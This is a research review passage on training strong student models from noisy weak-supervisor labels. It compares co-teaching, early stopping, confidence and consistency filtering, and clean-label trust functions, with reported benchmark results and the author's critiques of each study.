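Han and colleagues train two networks, A and B, which have the same architecture but start from different random weights. They repeat three steps for each batch of examples:

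1. Both networks compute their loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, up to a fixed share of the batch.
3. A updates its weights on B's picks, and B updates its weights on A's picks.

The share that each network keeps falls over time. In pass $T$ through the data, it is

$$R(T) = 1-\tau\,\min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the share of labels that are wrong and $T_k$ is 10. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the networks keep 95.5% of each batch in the first pass, 77.5% in the fifth and 55% from the tenth onwards. They can safely use nearly everything at first because they have not yet begun to memorise wrong labels.

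The swap is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. If a single network selects an example with a wrong label, training on it lowers that example's loss, so the network is more likely to select it again. A second network with different weights may not select it.

The table gives test accuracy (%) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The middle column shows self-paced MentorNet, which uses small-loss selection without a second network to cross-check the selection.

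| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Self-paced MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, each digit confused with one other | 56.52 | 80.88 | 87.63 |
| 50%, spread evenly over the other digits | 66.05 | 90.05 | 91.32 |
| 20%, spread evenly over the other digits | 94.05 | 96.70 | 97.25 |

Most of the improvement comes from the selection, and the swap adds between 0.55 and 6.75 points. But the comparison favours both methods. Han and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last ten of 200 passes, by which time an ordinary network has memorised many wrong labels. Stopping that network early would have given a stronger baseline. They also gave co-teaching the true share of wrong labels, and the errors they inserted depended only on the digit's class.

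### Co-teaching+

The two networks become more alike as training goes on. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports that the difference between the networks' predictions on MNIST shrank steadily. Once the networks agree, each one is in effect selecting its own training data again.

Co-teaching+ keeps the two networks different by first discarding every example on which they predict the same class. From the remainder, each network picks its low-loss examples for the other to train on, as in Co-teaching. This selection is still needed because many of the examples they disagree on have wrong labels.

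For real datasets, where estimates of $\tau$ are unreliable, Yu and colleagues continue to slowly reduce the share of examples kept after the first phase. With $\tau$ at 30%, the share drops to 70% in the first phase and then declines to 40% by the end of training.

On a yes-or-no task, whenever the two networks, A and B, disagree, one matches the weak label and the other contradicts it. A has low loss on the examples where it matches the label, so it mostly passes on labels that B contradicts. If A has learned one of the supervisor's errors and B has not, A passes the error to B. If both have learned it, they agree, so the procedure drops the example from training and the error stays. Correct answers spread between the networks in the same way, so the result depends on whether correct answers or the supervisor's errors are easier for the networks to learn.

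### When the wrong labels have low loss

Networks learn easy patterns first, whether or not those patterns are correct. In the earlier example, the supervisor mislabels the longest 30% of prompts. A student that has learned this pattern might give each wrong label a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If it gives the correct label on a difficult short prompt a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. Small-loss selection then keeps the wrong label and discards the correct one.

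Suppose 300 of 1,000 such labels are wrong, and the method discards the 300 labels with the highest loss, all of which are correct. The remaining 700 still include the 300 wrong labels, so label accuracy falls from 70% to 57%. Burns and colleagues found that their student models learned errors on long prompts much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors, so this worry is not only theoretical.

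Small-loss selection, much like the pseudolabel correction of Lang and colleagues, requires that the student cannot easily fit the supervisor's mistakes. It should therefore work best where naive fine-tuning already works well, which limits how much it can add.

A second network helps only if it rejects errors that the first one accepts. The networks of Han and colleagues began with different random weights, but two copies of a strong student begin with the same pretrained weights. In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues even initialized the new output layer with the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Unless dropout or another source of randomness separated them, two such copies would compute the same losses on the same batch, pick the same examples and make the same update. Giving each copy a different random output layer would make them differ, but their shared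 pretraining would still largely determine which errors each copy learns easily.

Comparing the students also cannot reveal the errors they share. Li and Cai make this point about groups of supervisors, and the same algebra applies to two students. If each prediction is the truth plus an error, subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the truth and any error common to both, leaving only the difference between their errors.

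*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether a supervisor's similarity to its student before training predicts the student's gain, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on accuracy. Two students with the same pretraining can probably learn less from each other than two from different model families.

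### Overfitting to the supervisor

Early stopping needs no second network and no estimate of the error rate, but it requires choosing when to stop. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained their students for up to two passes over the data and stopped according to accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping at the best point by true labels gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end and about 0.10 higher than stopping by weak labels, so stopping by weak labels captured only about a third of the available gain. Both differences may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

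On the reward-modelling task, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data if the supervisor was much weaker. It typically rose throughout when the two were closer in size. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so the early decline must come from something it learned from earlier labels that made it worse on new examples, not from memorising individual labels. This would be expected if the supervisor's errors follow a pattern.

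Systematic errors also make weak labels a poor guide to when to stop training. If the label errors are random, validation scores still show roughly when to stop. But if the supervisor makes systematic errors and also labels the validation set, a student's validation score improves as it begins to copy those errors.

The confidence loss reduces the problem. On language tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, choosing the stopping point by true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 0.15 with naive fine-tuning but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. Part of the confidence loss's benefit may therefore come from preventing the decline late in training.

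Stronger weight decay and dropout had not helped Burns and colleagues, and three further changes to training brought no improvement over naive fine-tuning either:

- LoRA, which restricts the change in each layer to a low-rank matrix, with various ranks
- a moving average of the weights over the course of training
- training a linear classifier on the frozen student first, then fine-tuning all the layers

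These failures fit the systematic-error explanation, because restricting complexity does little to stop students from learning an error that is simple to represent. But the failures would also be expected if the students imitated their supervisors too poorly for such restrictions to matter.

### Two theories of overtraining

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a case where early stopping works almost perfectly. Each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor is a linear network that can learn only the easy signals, so it guesses on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both.

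The supervisor labels the mixed inputs correctly because of their easy signals, and the student learns from those labels what the hard signals mean. Oh et al. prove that, with enough data, the student at some point early in training predicts the true answer for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. At that point, its error on new examples is close to zero.

After that point, the student fits the correct labels so well that they hardly influence it. The wrong labels still have high loss, so they increasingly determine the updates, and the student starts to lose the signals it had learned. In a simulation with 20,000 labels from a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy, the student's accuracy became nearly perfect and then declined. After long training, it was often close to the supervisor's or below it. The paper shows this late decline in experiments but does not prove it.

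The result depends on the favourable assumption that there are enough mixed inputs for correct labels to far outnumber wrong ones for each hard signal. If the supervisor were consistently wrong about some hard signal, the student would learn the wrong meaning from the start, and there would be no good time to stop training.

Oh and colleagues also ran a test on modified MNIST images. The student's average gain over its supervisor was −1.4 points with 500 labels, +2.4 with 1,000 and +0.7 with 2,500. This rise and fall agrees with the theory, but the evidence is weak because the students' accuracy had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points over five runs.

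*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the damage from excessive training on the supervisor's labels to forgetting. In its model, the student already has a hard skill from pretraining and needs to learn only an easy, task-specific skill from the supervisor. A single training step can teach the easy skill while preserving the hard one, but too much training can erase the hard skill.

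Forgetting is an alternative explanation to imitation, and it predicts different mistakes. A student that copies its supervisor should get worse mainly on examples the supervisor gets wrong, while one that forgets a skill should also get worse on examples the supervisor gets right. Tracking the two groups of examples separately during training would help distinguish the mechanisms. The distinction matters when choosing a method because even a perfect filter for wrong labels would not necessarily prevent forgetting.

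### Tests on a pretrained language model

The closest tests of co-teaching on a pretrained model used BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) inserted random label errors into two English datasets, AG-News and IMDB. They also used news headlines in Yorùbá and Hausa that keyword rules had labelled. One rule assigned headlines to the class "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. The rules' errors depend on the words in the headline, so a model can learn them.

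They compared co-teaching, label smoothing and two versions of a noise matrix, which models how often examples of each class get another class's label. All four methods used early stopping on a noisy validation set, and they gave co-teaching the true error rate. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | AG-News, 70% random errors | IMDB, 40% random errors | Yorùbá, 33% rule errors | Hausa, 50% rule errors |
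|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 94.40 | 93.98 | 74.45 | 83.55 |
| Noisy labels, no early stopping | 43.78 | 65.05 | 63.88 | 46.98 |
| Noisy labels, early stopping | 85.49 | 85.88 | 64.72 | 46.97 |
| Co-teaching | 84.74 | 89.36 | 61.37 | 31.65 |
| Best of the four methods | 86.64 | 89.36 | 65.96 | 46.58 |

When the label errors were random, early stopping recovered most of the lost accuracy, 42 points on AG-News and 21 on IMDB. Co-teaching added another 3.5 points on IMDB but nothing on AG-News. When the errors came from labeling rules, early stopping made almost no difference. BERT ended up about as accurate as its labels, which were right 67% of the time in Yorùbá and 50% in Hausa. The best method raised accuracy by 1.24 points on Yorùbá. No method helped on Hausa, and co-teaching lowered accuracy there by 15 points.

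Zhu and colleagues also checked whether loss could identify the wrong labels. With random errors, loss separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC above 0.90. With rule errors, the AUC was much lower, and none of the methods raised it. This is direct evidence that the early-learning assumption fails when errors are easy to learn. Hausa is an extreme case, however, because wrong labels outnumber correct ones for the class "Nigeria", so no method that follows the majority can correct them.

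*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023), a follow-up, found co-teaching less harmful than Zhu and colleagues had. Co-teaching reached 48.11% on Hausa and 64.38% on Yorùbá, roughly level with plain BERT. The two papers' baseline figures match, so the 16-point difference between their co-teaching results on Hausa probably comes from how each team ran the method. A method this sensitive to its settings is risky when there are no true labels for choosing them.

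Agro and Aldarmaki also used loss to clean the data before training. They trained BERT on part of the data, measured its loss on the rest and removed examples whose loss exceeded a threshold. The share of wrong labels fell only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá. BERT had not trained on the examples it scored, so memorisation cannot explain its low loss on wrong labels. It had learned the keyword rules' errors and repeated them on new headlines.

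One method, CETA, trains two classifiers on top of a shared network and uses only examples on which they agree. It improved on plain BERT by 2.3 points on Hausa and 3.4 on Yorùbá. But on each of two datasets with errors derived from human annotators, both CETA and co-teaching did worse than plain BERT at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. No method in the study helped consistently across datasets.

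### Labels from language models

Keyword rules are cruder than a trained model, and their errors may be easier to copy. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, tested co-teaching on labels from large language models. Their student was BERT, so the labeller was the stronger model, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on SemEval, a dataset about relations between words, which the language models labelled without worked examples.

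| Source of the labels | Labels or labeller | Plain BERT | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 50.00 | 65.06 | 70.27 |
| Artificial errors that depend on the input | 50.00 | 59.83 | 67.13 |
| Llama-3-70b | 47.50 | 51.59 | 52.45 |
| GPT-4o | 56.50 | 58.63 | 62.82 |
| Hand-written rules | 82.50 | 84.13 | 78.98 |

Plain BERT was 15 points more accurate than the labels with random errors but only 4 points more accurate than Llama's labels, although the two sets had similar error rates. Co-teaching added another 5.2 points with random errors and 0.9 with Llama's. Ye and colleagues tested five language models, each with and without worked examples in the prompt. Co-teaching raised accuracy by 4.2 points in both GPT-4o cases, with no obvious explanation, and changed it by between −1.2 and +1.2 points in the eight cases with other models.

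The largest gain, 7.3 points, came with artificial errors that depend on the input, so small-loss selection can still work on such errors. As in the theory, its success seems to depend on whether the student learns the errors as readily as the task.

The study also suggests that a model's systematic errors can be partly corrected without clean labels. Ye and colleagues' method, SiDyP, finds alternative labels among similar examples and refines them with a generative model. On Llama's labels, it reached 64.26%, 12.7 points higher than plain BERT. Low loss, by contrast, was a poor way to find Llama's errors. It is doubtful that SiDyP's gain would carry over to strong students, because EleutherAI's filters based on similar examples, including TopoFilter, did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

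### Consistency checks in place of an error rate

Small-loss selection requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, found that existing estimators gave values far from the true rates in weak-to-strong training, and attributed this to the estimators' assumption that models or examples are independent.

If two classifiers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 68% of them. If they share most of their errors, they might agree on 92%. An estimator that assumes independence would then put each classifier's error rate at about 4% instead of 20%.

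Liu and Alahi therefore replaced the estimate with two consistency checks. Their student was a DINOv2 vision model, and their supervisors were based on AlexNet, a much older network. They started with one general supervisor and then brought in two, four and eight specialists, each covering a different part of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At each stage, the procedure has four steps:

1. Assign each image to the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction.
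2. Train a separate local student on each specialist's labels.
3. Keep a label only if the local student roughly agrees with the specialist, and the main student roughly agrees with the local one.
4. Train the main student on the labels that remain.

In the experiments, rough agreement meant agreement within the top three classes, so each round removed only the most suspicious labels. With eight specialists, PGR on ImageNet rose by more than 0.15 over naive fine-tuning with a single supervisor. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other kinds of image, six specialists raised PGR by 0.17 with hard labels and 0.14 with soft labels.

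It is unclear how much of this gain came from removing errors. Liu and Alahi plot results with and without the checks and report that the checks helped in every setting, but they do not quantify the checks' share of the gain. Adding specialists also brought new information. When an oracle chose the right specialist for each image, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the supervisors' combined accuracy by more than five points, and the assignment method achieved about two-thirds of that increase. The checks and the added specialists also interact, since on DomainNet going from two to six specialists helped most when the checks were in use. The overall gain is therefore not comparable with that of a method that has only one supervisor.

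The checks share the weakness of small-loss selection. A local student that has learned its specialist's errors will agree with them, and the main student may agree as well. The top-three rule also cannot be applied directly to a yes-or-no task, because both answers are always in the top three.

### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have tested unmodified co-teaching between two strong students that learn from a weak supervisor. The closest work is Liu and Alahi's consistency checks. The BERT studies used other kinds of labels, and their small gains suggest that gains would also be small with a weak supervisor. The result could differ, however, because large students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors than small ones do.

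Such a test would need two different students, preferably from separately pretrained model families. It would also need a faster schedule for filtering labels. In the original method, the share of labels kept reaches its final value only in the tenth pass through the data, whereas strong students usually train for one to three passes. With an error rate of 30%, the networks would still keep 94% of the labels in the second pass.

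Researchers would have to estimate the error rate, for example from 100 clean labels, which would give a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points if the rate were 30%. Every method in the comparison should then have the same 100 labels. The comparison should include naive fine-tuning with the same stopping rule, small-loss selection with one student, and the average prediction of two naive students. The last of these would help show whether a gain could come simply from training two models.

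The students' accuracy alone would not show why co-teaching worked or failed, so after training the researchers should also check the labels the students kept against the true labels. If the kept labels were no more accurate than the full set, the supervisor's errors must have had low loss, as the systematic-error explanation predicts. If they were more accurate but the students did not improve, co-teaching probably removed errors that naive students would have ignored anyway.

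## Filtering and reweighting labels by estimated reliability

Small-loss selection keeps the errors that the student learns most easily. Other methods don't use the student's loss to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. Some rely on the supervisor's confidence or on how consistently it answers. Others use known correct answers to train a separate model that predicts which labels are wrong.

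### Dropping, reweighting and replacing labels

Suppose that example $i$ has the weak label $q_i$ and the weight $r_i$, and that the student minimises

$$\sum_i r_i\,\text{CE}(q_i, p_i).$$

Naive fine-tuning sets every weight to 1. Filtering sets the weight of a doubtful example to 0, and reweighting sets it between 0 and 1. Replacement keeps the weight unchanged and changes $q_i$, which requires a better source of answers for that example.

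Suppose the student has to give the same answer to ten similar questions, six of which are mislabelled. With equal weights, the wrong answer fits best. If the wrong labels have a weight of 0.5 and the right ones a weight of 1, the right answer fits best, with a total weight of 4 against 3. But if all ten have a weight of 0.5, the wrong answer still fits best. Reweighting can therefore reverse an error only if the reliability estimate separates right from wrong labels among similar questions. If the whole group is rated as doubtful, it is better to drop it, provided that the student can answer those questions from pretraining or from what it learns elsewhere.

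### Calibration

A supervisor is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy:

$$P(\text{label is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

If a supervisor is calibrated, 90% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful for filtering. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate right labels from wrong ones.

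Calibration is also an average over all the labels with the same confidence, and it can hide a large error on one kind of input. The supervisor in this example is calibrated at both levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Prompts | Labels | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | short | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| 0.9 | long | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 0.6 | short | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

A filter that keeps only labels with confidence above 0.8 raises label accuracy from 75% to 90%. It also keeps every long prompt, which doubles their share of the training data from 5% to 10%. Long prompts account for 16% of the errors before filtering and 82% after. The filter has mostly removed scattered errors, which the student could have averaged out, and kept the systematic ones.

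### Keeping only the most confident labels

Burns and colleagues tested a simple confidence filter on language tasks and chess puzzles. They trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. The weak labels were typically well calibrated, but the filter helped only when label accuracy was very low, about 60%, and stopped helping when it reached about 70% to 80%. This experiment was preliminary, like their test of generalized cross-entropy.

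Systematic errors could explain this result, but so could the loss of data. Measured by Diochnos's guarantee for random errors, a label from a source that is 60% accurate is worth $(1-2\times 0.4)^2 = 0.04$ of a clean label. This rises to 0.16 at 70% accuracy and 0.36 at 80%. A filter that keeps a tenth of the labels and removes every error leaves 0.10 clean labels per original label, which is better than using every label at 60% accuracy but worse than using every label at 70%.

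For filters that keep between 5% and 20% of the labels, the break-even accuracy is between 61% and 72%, close to where Burns and colleagues found that filtering stopped helping. The guarantee does not model how a pretrained network learns, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the agreement means that the failure of confidence filtering is only weak evidence for systematic errors.

### Label accuracy and coverage of hard examples

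Supervisors are usually less confident on hard questions, so a stricter confidence filter leaves examples that are more accurately labeled but also easier.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on MATH, a set of mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. As the filter became stricter, label accuracy rose, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. The student's accuracy improved at first, then declined while label accuracy was still rising.

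Burns and colleagues separated the effect of coverage from that of label errors by training models on easy examples with true labels. In chess, they used only puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the average test puzzle, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, adding harder examples generally raised accuracy even when the number of examples stayed the same. However, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, so the effect of losing hard examples varies.

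The harm from selecting easier examples seems to grow with the student's size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues randomly sampled weakly labelled chess puzzles to match the mix of difficulties that a reliability filter selects, which was easier than the full set. Compared with an ordinary random sample, the easier one raised accuracy by 2.7 points for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but lowered it by 1.0 point for the 8-billion-parameter student and by 2.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter one.

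### Asking the supervisor several times

Consistency is another measure of confidence, and it needs only the supervisor's answers. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, the researchers put each question to the supervisor in several versions. For multiple-choice questions they reordered the options, and for mathematics problems GPT-4o reworded the text. If the supervisor gives answer $k$ in a fraction $p_k$ of cases, its uncertainty is the entropy

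$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Uncertainty filtering keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. Reliability reweighting keeps every question and gives answer $k$ the weight

$$\frac{e^{p_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.2.$$

If four of five versions yield answer A and one yields B, the entropy is 0.50, and the weights are 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B. Neither method uses clean labels.

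The researchers tested four pairs of Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the naive students' accuracy in per cent and each method's difference from it in percentage points. Ranges cover the four pairs. Using several versions of each question enlarges the training set, so two columns show results for a sample the same size as the naive student's data.

| Dataset | Naive | Filtering, same size | Reweighting, same size | Filtering, all data | Reweighting, all data |
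|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 78.6 to 86.6 | −1.2 to +5.5 | −4.5 to +3.6 | +1.5 to +7.5 | +0.7 to +6.2 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 44.4 to 58.8 | 0.0 to +2.3 | +0.7 to +6.2 | −5.1 to +5.6 | −0.2 to +5.7 |
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 60.5 to 73.4 | +8.2 to +19.9 | +1.9 to +10.1 | +8.6 to +20.4 | +7.4 to +17.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.9 to 9.2 | +0.3 to +1.3 | −0.7 to +1.6 | 0.0 to +1.3 | −0.1 to +3.2 |

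The largest gains are on ETHICS, where the naive students finished 5.6 to 22.5 points below their supervisors. Filtering mostly reversed that loss, and with all the data, two of the four filtered students still scored below their supervisors. The naive students were also trained on only one version of each question. No student was trained on all the versions without filtering, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra versions.

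Varying the prompt exposes only errors that depend on the part being varied. A supervisor that tends to choose the first option will change its answer when the order of the options changes, so the filter can catch this systematic error. A supervisor that misunderstands the question may give the same wrong answer every time. The entropy of its answers is then 0, so the wrong label gets full weight. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may be less effective when a supervisor is consistently wrong.

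### Relabelling the questions a filter discards

Shi and colleagues use repeated sampling too, but they try to recover the hard questions. Their method has two stages:

1. The supervisor answers each question ten times, reasoning step by step. If the most common answer is frequent enough, the question stays in the training set with that answer, and the strong student trains on this set.
2. The trained student answers the discarded questions several times. Its consistent answers join the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the combined set.

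The table shows accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets. The Llama 3 supervisor and student have 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the Deepseek models have 7 and 67 billion.

| Models | Task | Naive | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | GSM8K | 75.20 (0.07) | 80.28 (0.99) | 81.50 (1.21) |
| Llama 3 | MATH | 27.2 (0.36) | 34.4 (1.13) | 35.2 (1.21) |
| Deepseek | GSM8K | 62.39 (0.51) | 71.11 (0.83) | 72.94 (0.90) |
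| Deepseek | MATH | 16.8 (0.66) | 21.2 (1.20) | 21.8 (1.27) |

Shi and colleagues report 18.2% accuracy for the naive Llama student on MATH, but this does not match their PGR of 0.36. The table gives the accuracy that the PGR implies.

The first stage adds 4.4 to 8.7 points, and the second adds only 0.6 to 1.8. The MATH test has 500 problems, so the second-stage gains there amount to four problems for Llama and three for Deepseek. Shi and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds by experiment, and the best values differed considerably between tasks. PGRs above 1 suggest a low ceiling, perhaps because the students learned more from the supervisors' worked solutions than from the datasets' own.

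The better evidence for the second stage is the effect of its filter. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding only the student's consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.68 to 1.90 points at all four thresholds, while adding all of its answers left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.23 points. Both EleutherAI and Zhou and colleagues had found no benefit when a student relabelled its whole training set, which would replace many correct weak labels. Here the student replaces labels only where its supervisor was inconsistent.

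### Agreement between labellers

Using several different labellers can reveal errors that asking one supervisor repeatedly cannot. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. The task was to predict how switching off one gene affects another, and expert labels for every step would be very expensive.

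They obtained labels for each step in two ways. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged the step under three different prompts. Smaller models also continued the reasoning from that step many times, and the step counted as correct if more than half of the continuations reached the true final answer. A majority vote of all the labellers gave the training label. Chan and colleagues then calculated two reliability scores:

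- Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the labellers' yes-or-no verdicts on the step. It is 1 if they all agree and 0.75 if they split evenly.
- Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps.

The method sorts the steps into four groups by whether each of the two scores is high or low. It selects reasoning chains so that the four groups are about equally common in the training data. It can also exclude any group's labels from the loss.

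The student had 4 billion parameters, and Chan and colleagues used it to choose the best of eight candidate answers. On a type of cell absent from its training data, a student trained on 100,000 selected chains reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for training on all 351,000 chains. On a task that links genetic variants to disease, selection raised the weighted F1 score from 87.40% to about 89%. But when another model generated the candidate answers for the gene task, selection lowered the average score from 70.59% to 69.73% or 68.43%, depending on how the method chose similar steps. Selection therefore greatly reduces the amount of training data but does not consistently improve performance.

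The method uses no clean labels for steps, but both the judge and the continuation test rely on the true final answers. The judge is also much larger than the student, so this is not strictly weak-to-strong training. The accompanying theory assumes that the reliability score equals the probability of a correct label for every step, which is a much stronger assumption than average calibration. It fails if all the labellers share a misconception, because their agreement is then high even though the label is wrong, and agreement on similar steps is probably high too.

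### Using the student's answer where it probably knows

With some clean labels, researchers can train a model to predict correctness directly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* applies this to the student. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first answers science questions from the ARC dataset, whose true answers are known. It then learns to predict the probability that its own answer will be right, which the researchers call P(IK), for "I know".

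On the target task, the student trains on its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8 and on the weak label otherwise. The method also moves each remaining weak label slightly towards the labels of similar examples. Like the confidence loss, it trains the student partly on its own predictions, but it uses true answers from another dataset to help decide which predictions to trust.

On three question-answering datasets, the method gained 2.8 to 5.4 points over naive fine-tuning with a GPT-2 supervisor, and about 2.5 points on each dataset with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor. It beat the best of the other losses tested, which included the confidence loss and reverse KL, by 0.06 to 2.35 points.

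Part of the gain came from extra training on ARC. In one control with the Qwen supervisor, the student learned from the ARC answers as a second task but still used every weak label. It gained 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points on the three datasets, compared with 2.5 for the full method. Comparing the method only with naive fine-tuning therefore overstates the benefit of selection.

### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use clean labels to predict when the supervisor is right. Their trust function is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of its answer as input. They train it on a dataset with true answers, where they can mark each of the supervisor's answers as right or wrong. They then apply it to a new dataset without using that dataset's true answers and keep the labels it scores highest.

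For question answering, the trust function was trained on MMLU, and the students were trained on five other datasets. For chess, the labelled and unlabelled puzzles came from the same collection. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each way of choosing examples and a random choice of weak labels. The last column is for students trained on the same number of true labels.

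| Task | Students | Supervisor's confidence | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 8 | −0.3 to +0.4 | +1.0 to +6.2 | +0.6 to +6.5 |
| Chess puzzles | 8 | −0.6 to +9.9 | +2.7 to +8.4 | +0.9 to +16.2 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 students | 4 | −0.5 to +1.1 | +0.6 to +2.4 | +1.4 to +3.3 |
| MATH, Llama student | 1 | −1.6 | +8.1 | +8.8 |

This comparison is the most direct evidence that clean labels explain much of the difference between filtering methods, because it used the same supervisor, student and number of examples throughout. On question answering, filtering by the supervisor's confidence gained almost nothing, while the trust function recovered most or all of the benefit of true labels.

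Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a result near-lossless when a statistical test finds no difference between the student and one trained on true labels. Five of the eight question-answering students met this standard, and a sixth did significantly better than one trained on true labels. In chess, however, OLMo2 students with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 11.7 and 13.0 points below students trained on true labels.

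The clean labels also complicate the comparison because it does not include a student fine-tuned directly on the MMLU answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the target dataset's true labels to decide how many question-answering examples to keep, although every method kept the same number. In a chess test, the trust function's AUC for separating right from wrong labels rose from 0.76 with 100 clean labels to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000, but anyone with 50,000 clean labels for the target task could train the student on them directly.

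In chess, too, removing errors explains only part of the gains. About 5% of the selected moves differed from the puzzle's official answer. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced those moves with the official ones, all four students they tested became slightly less accurate. Some of the supposed errors were strong alternative moves. The choice of puzzles also helped. With official answers for both sets, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 43.6% accuracy when trained on the selected puzzles and 39.9% when trained on a random sample.

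### What clean labels reveal about systematic errors

A supervisor's confidence cannot show that the supervisor is overconfident on one kind of input. In the calibration example, the supervisor labels both long and short prompts with a confidence of 0.9. A trust function that has seen true answers to some long prompts can learn that the supervisor is usually wrong about them, if the activations distinguish long prompts from short ones. These true answers supply the outside information that the identifiability argument requires.

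One of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments also bears on whether real errors are systematic. When the trust function was given the supervisor's activations at the end of the question, before the supervisor had answered, its AUC was 0.74, so at least some of the errors were predictable from the input. This may only mean that hard puzzles have more errors, which is less harmful than a region where most labels are wrong. With activations from the end of the answer, the AUC rose to 0.96, so these contained much more information about whether that particular answer was right.

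Removing the long prompts protects the student from their wrong labels but does not teach it how to answer them. Its success on long prompts then depends on pretraining and on what it can carry over from short ones. Correcting the errors requires better labels for the long prompts, perhaps from the student itself.

Clean labels can also help to set the filter's threshold. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest choosing the lowest threshold $\theta$ at which an upper bound on the error rate stays below a target:

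$$\hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n(\theta)}} \le \alpha.$$

Here $\hat r(\theta)$ is the observed error rate among the $n(\theta)$ clean examples above the threshold, $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. In chess, with 3,000 clean examples and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ set to 0.1, the rule kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and their actual error rate was below 10%. But the bound is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance. When it was corrected for trying 3,000 thresholds, none of them met the target. The bound also applies only to the average error rate, so a small group of inputs can still have mostly wrong labels.

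### When the labelled data lack the hard cases

A reliability model learns about the supervisor's errors from its training data. If those data contain no long prompts, they give no direct evidence about whether the supervisor is right on long prompts.

The P(IK) classifier performed much worse outside its training domain. After training on ARC, its AUC was 0.89 on another set of science questions, but 0.64 on the harder commonsense dataset WinoGrande and 0.48 on GSM8K mathematics (0.50 is chance). A classifier trained on GSM8K reached 0.69 on that dataset, so the activations contained some useful information that the ARC-trained classifier had not learned to use. Similarly, a trust function trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on question answering.

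Filtering can also fail when problems get harder within the same subject. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust function on MATH and used it to filter a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor's answers to Omni-MATH, a harder collection of olympiad problems. Problems rated 4 or higher for difficulty made up 67% of the collection but only 12% of the selected examples. Only 10 of the 51 selected answers to these hard problems were correct, compared with 192 of the 239 selected answers to the easiest problems. Overall, 69% of the selected answers were correct, so the average alone doesn't show the failure on hard problems.

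Even so, students trained on these selected problems did slightly better than those trained on a random selection. The hard problems were only a small part of the training data, which limited the damage.

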